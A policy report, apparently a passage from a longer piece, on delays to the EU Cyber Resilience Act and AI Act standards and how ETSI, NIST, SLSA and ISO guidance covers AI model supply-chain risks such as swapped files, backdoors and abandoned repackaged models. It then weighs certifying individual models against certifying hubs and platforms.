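The standards for the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) are running late. The first general standards, including one on handling vulnerabilities, were due by 30 August 2026, and the standards for particular products by 30 October. In July the European Commission proposed moving these deadlines to 31 October and 31 December, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. The proposal, *Commission Implementing Decision amending Commission Implementing Decision C(2025)618 on a standardisation request* (2026), was open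 for feedback until 3 August. In November cyberresilienceact.eu's *Where the CRA stands today* still described it as a draft and listed the product standards as forthcoming.

ETSI has made the most visible progress, with 17 final drafts in formal approval. They cover products from routers to connected toys, and their comment periods end between mid-September and mid-November. But the act's list of important products doesn't include AI models, and the tablet reminder doesn't seem to fit any category on it, so the integrator would depend on the general standards. Under the original timetable, the general standards on products' security properties weren't due until 30 October 2027, six weeks before the main duties apply.

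A finished standard gives manufacturers no legal benefit until the EU cites it in its Official Journal. Manufacturers can comply with the law without a harmonised standard, but they must show by other means that their product is secure enough. This is harder for a small company with no lawyers or security staff.

The AI Act's standards are late too. Adam Leon Smith reports that they were due by August 2025, but that the standards bodies then expected to adopt them in 2026. The act requires high-risk systems to withstand attacks on their training data and on any pre-trained models they contain, so a good standard could give integrators a way to check a downloaded model. No cybersecurity standard seems to provide a presumption of conformity with the act yet. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the standards weren't ready.

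A high-risk AI system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets its security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. This doesn't apply to medical apps, because the Cyber Resilience Act exempts medical devices.

### What the standards cover in the medicine example

If the integrator followed every document in the first table, it would check for a swapped or damaged file several times. ETSI and NIST both call for publishers to supply hashes or signatures, the OpenSSF format specifies how to sign, and an SLSA record would show which platform had made the copy. The rules on origin also overlap, since ETSI, NIST, ISO and the G7 group all call for records of where data or models came from.

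ETSI and NIST both expect companies to test models before using them, so both nominally cover backdoors, although no test reliably finds every one. Rounding errors get less attention. No document contains a specific instruction for repackagers to compare a 4-bit copy with the original, so the best protection is ETSI's rule that the integrator repeat the evaluations.

The largest gap appears when someone in the chain stops responding. ETSI expects developers to pass security updates to operators, who then pass them to users. If the repackager has abandoned its account, no document makes anyone else responsible for quantizing the corrected model or warning the people who use the old copy.

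### How many organisations follow them

There seems to be no survey or audit showing how many AI developers follow EN 304 223 or SP 800-218A, and the indirect evidence isn't encouraging. The ETSI standard, EN 304 223, requires developers and operators to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, but more than a third of the AI companies in Piao and colleagues' 2025 survey had no public way to report one. The survey came out around the same time as the standard, so some of those companies may have added one since.

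In April 2026, NIST also knew of no outside organisation that had published its own adaptation of the software framework. This is weak evidence of low adoption, because a company can follow the guidance without publishing anything. Certificates are easier to observe. Amazon's cloud business announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in late 2024, and Anthropic announced one in early 2025. But companies rarely announce failed audits, so these announcements don't show what share of the industry would pass.

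### Arguments over certification

A small integrator can't inspect a developer's training systems, and a large developer won't let every customer inspect them. One independent audit could serve all the customers and would be better evidence than an unchecked model card. Buyers could require an audit certificate in their contracts, as SLSA suggests they might require its levels, and a developer that had paid for good security could prove it.

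Opponents can point out that certificates go out of date quickly, because a developer can release several models between audits, which may be a year apart. A certificate for the developer's processes doesn't cover the modifier's training or the repackager's copy, although customers may assume it does. Audits also give large companies an advantage, because volunteers can't afford them. If hubs accepted only certified models, they would lose many of the people who adapt and repair open weights.

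The case against certifying individual models is particularly strong because Hugging Face receives about 14,000 new models a week. If a thorough audit of each model took one person a week, the hub would need 14,000 auditors to keep up.

It makes more sense to certify the relatively few hubs, training platforms and quantization services that handle many models. SLSA follows this principle for software. People examine a few platforms closely, and programs then check the signed records of everything those platforms produce. An auditor could establish whether a platform protects its signing keys and keeps customers' jobs apart, which are much narrower questions than whether a model is safe.
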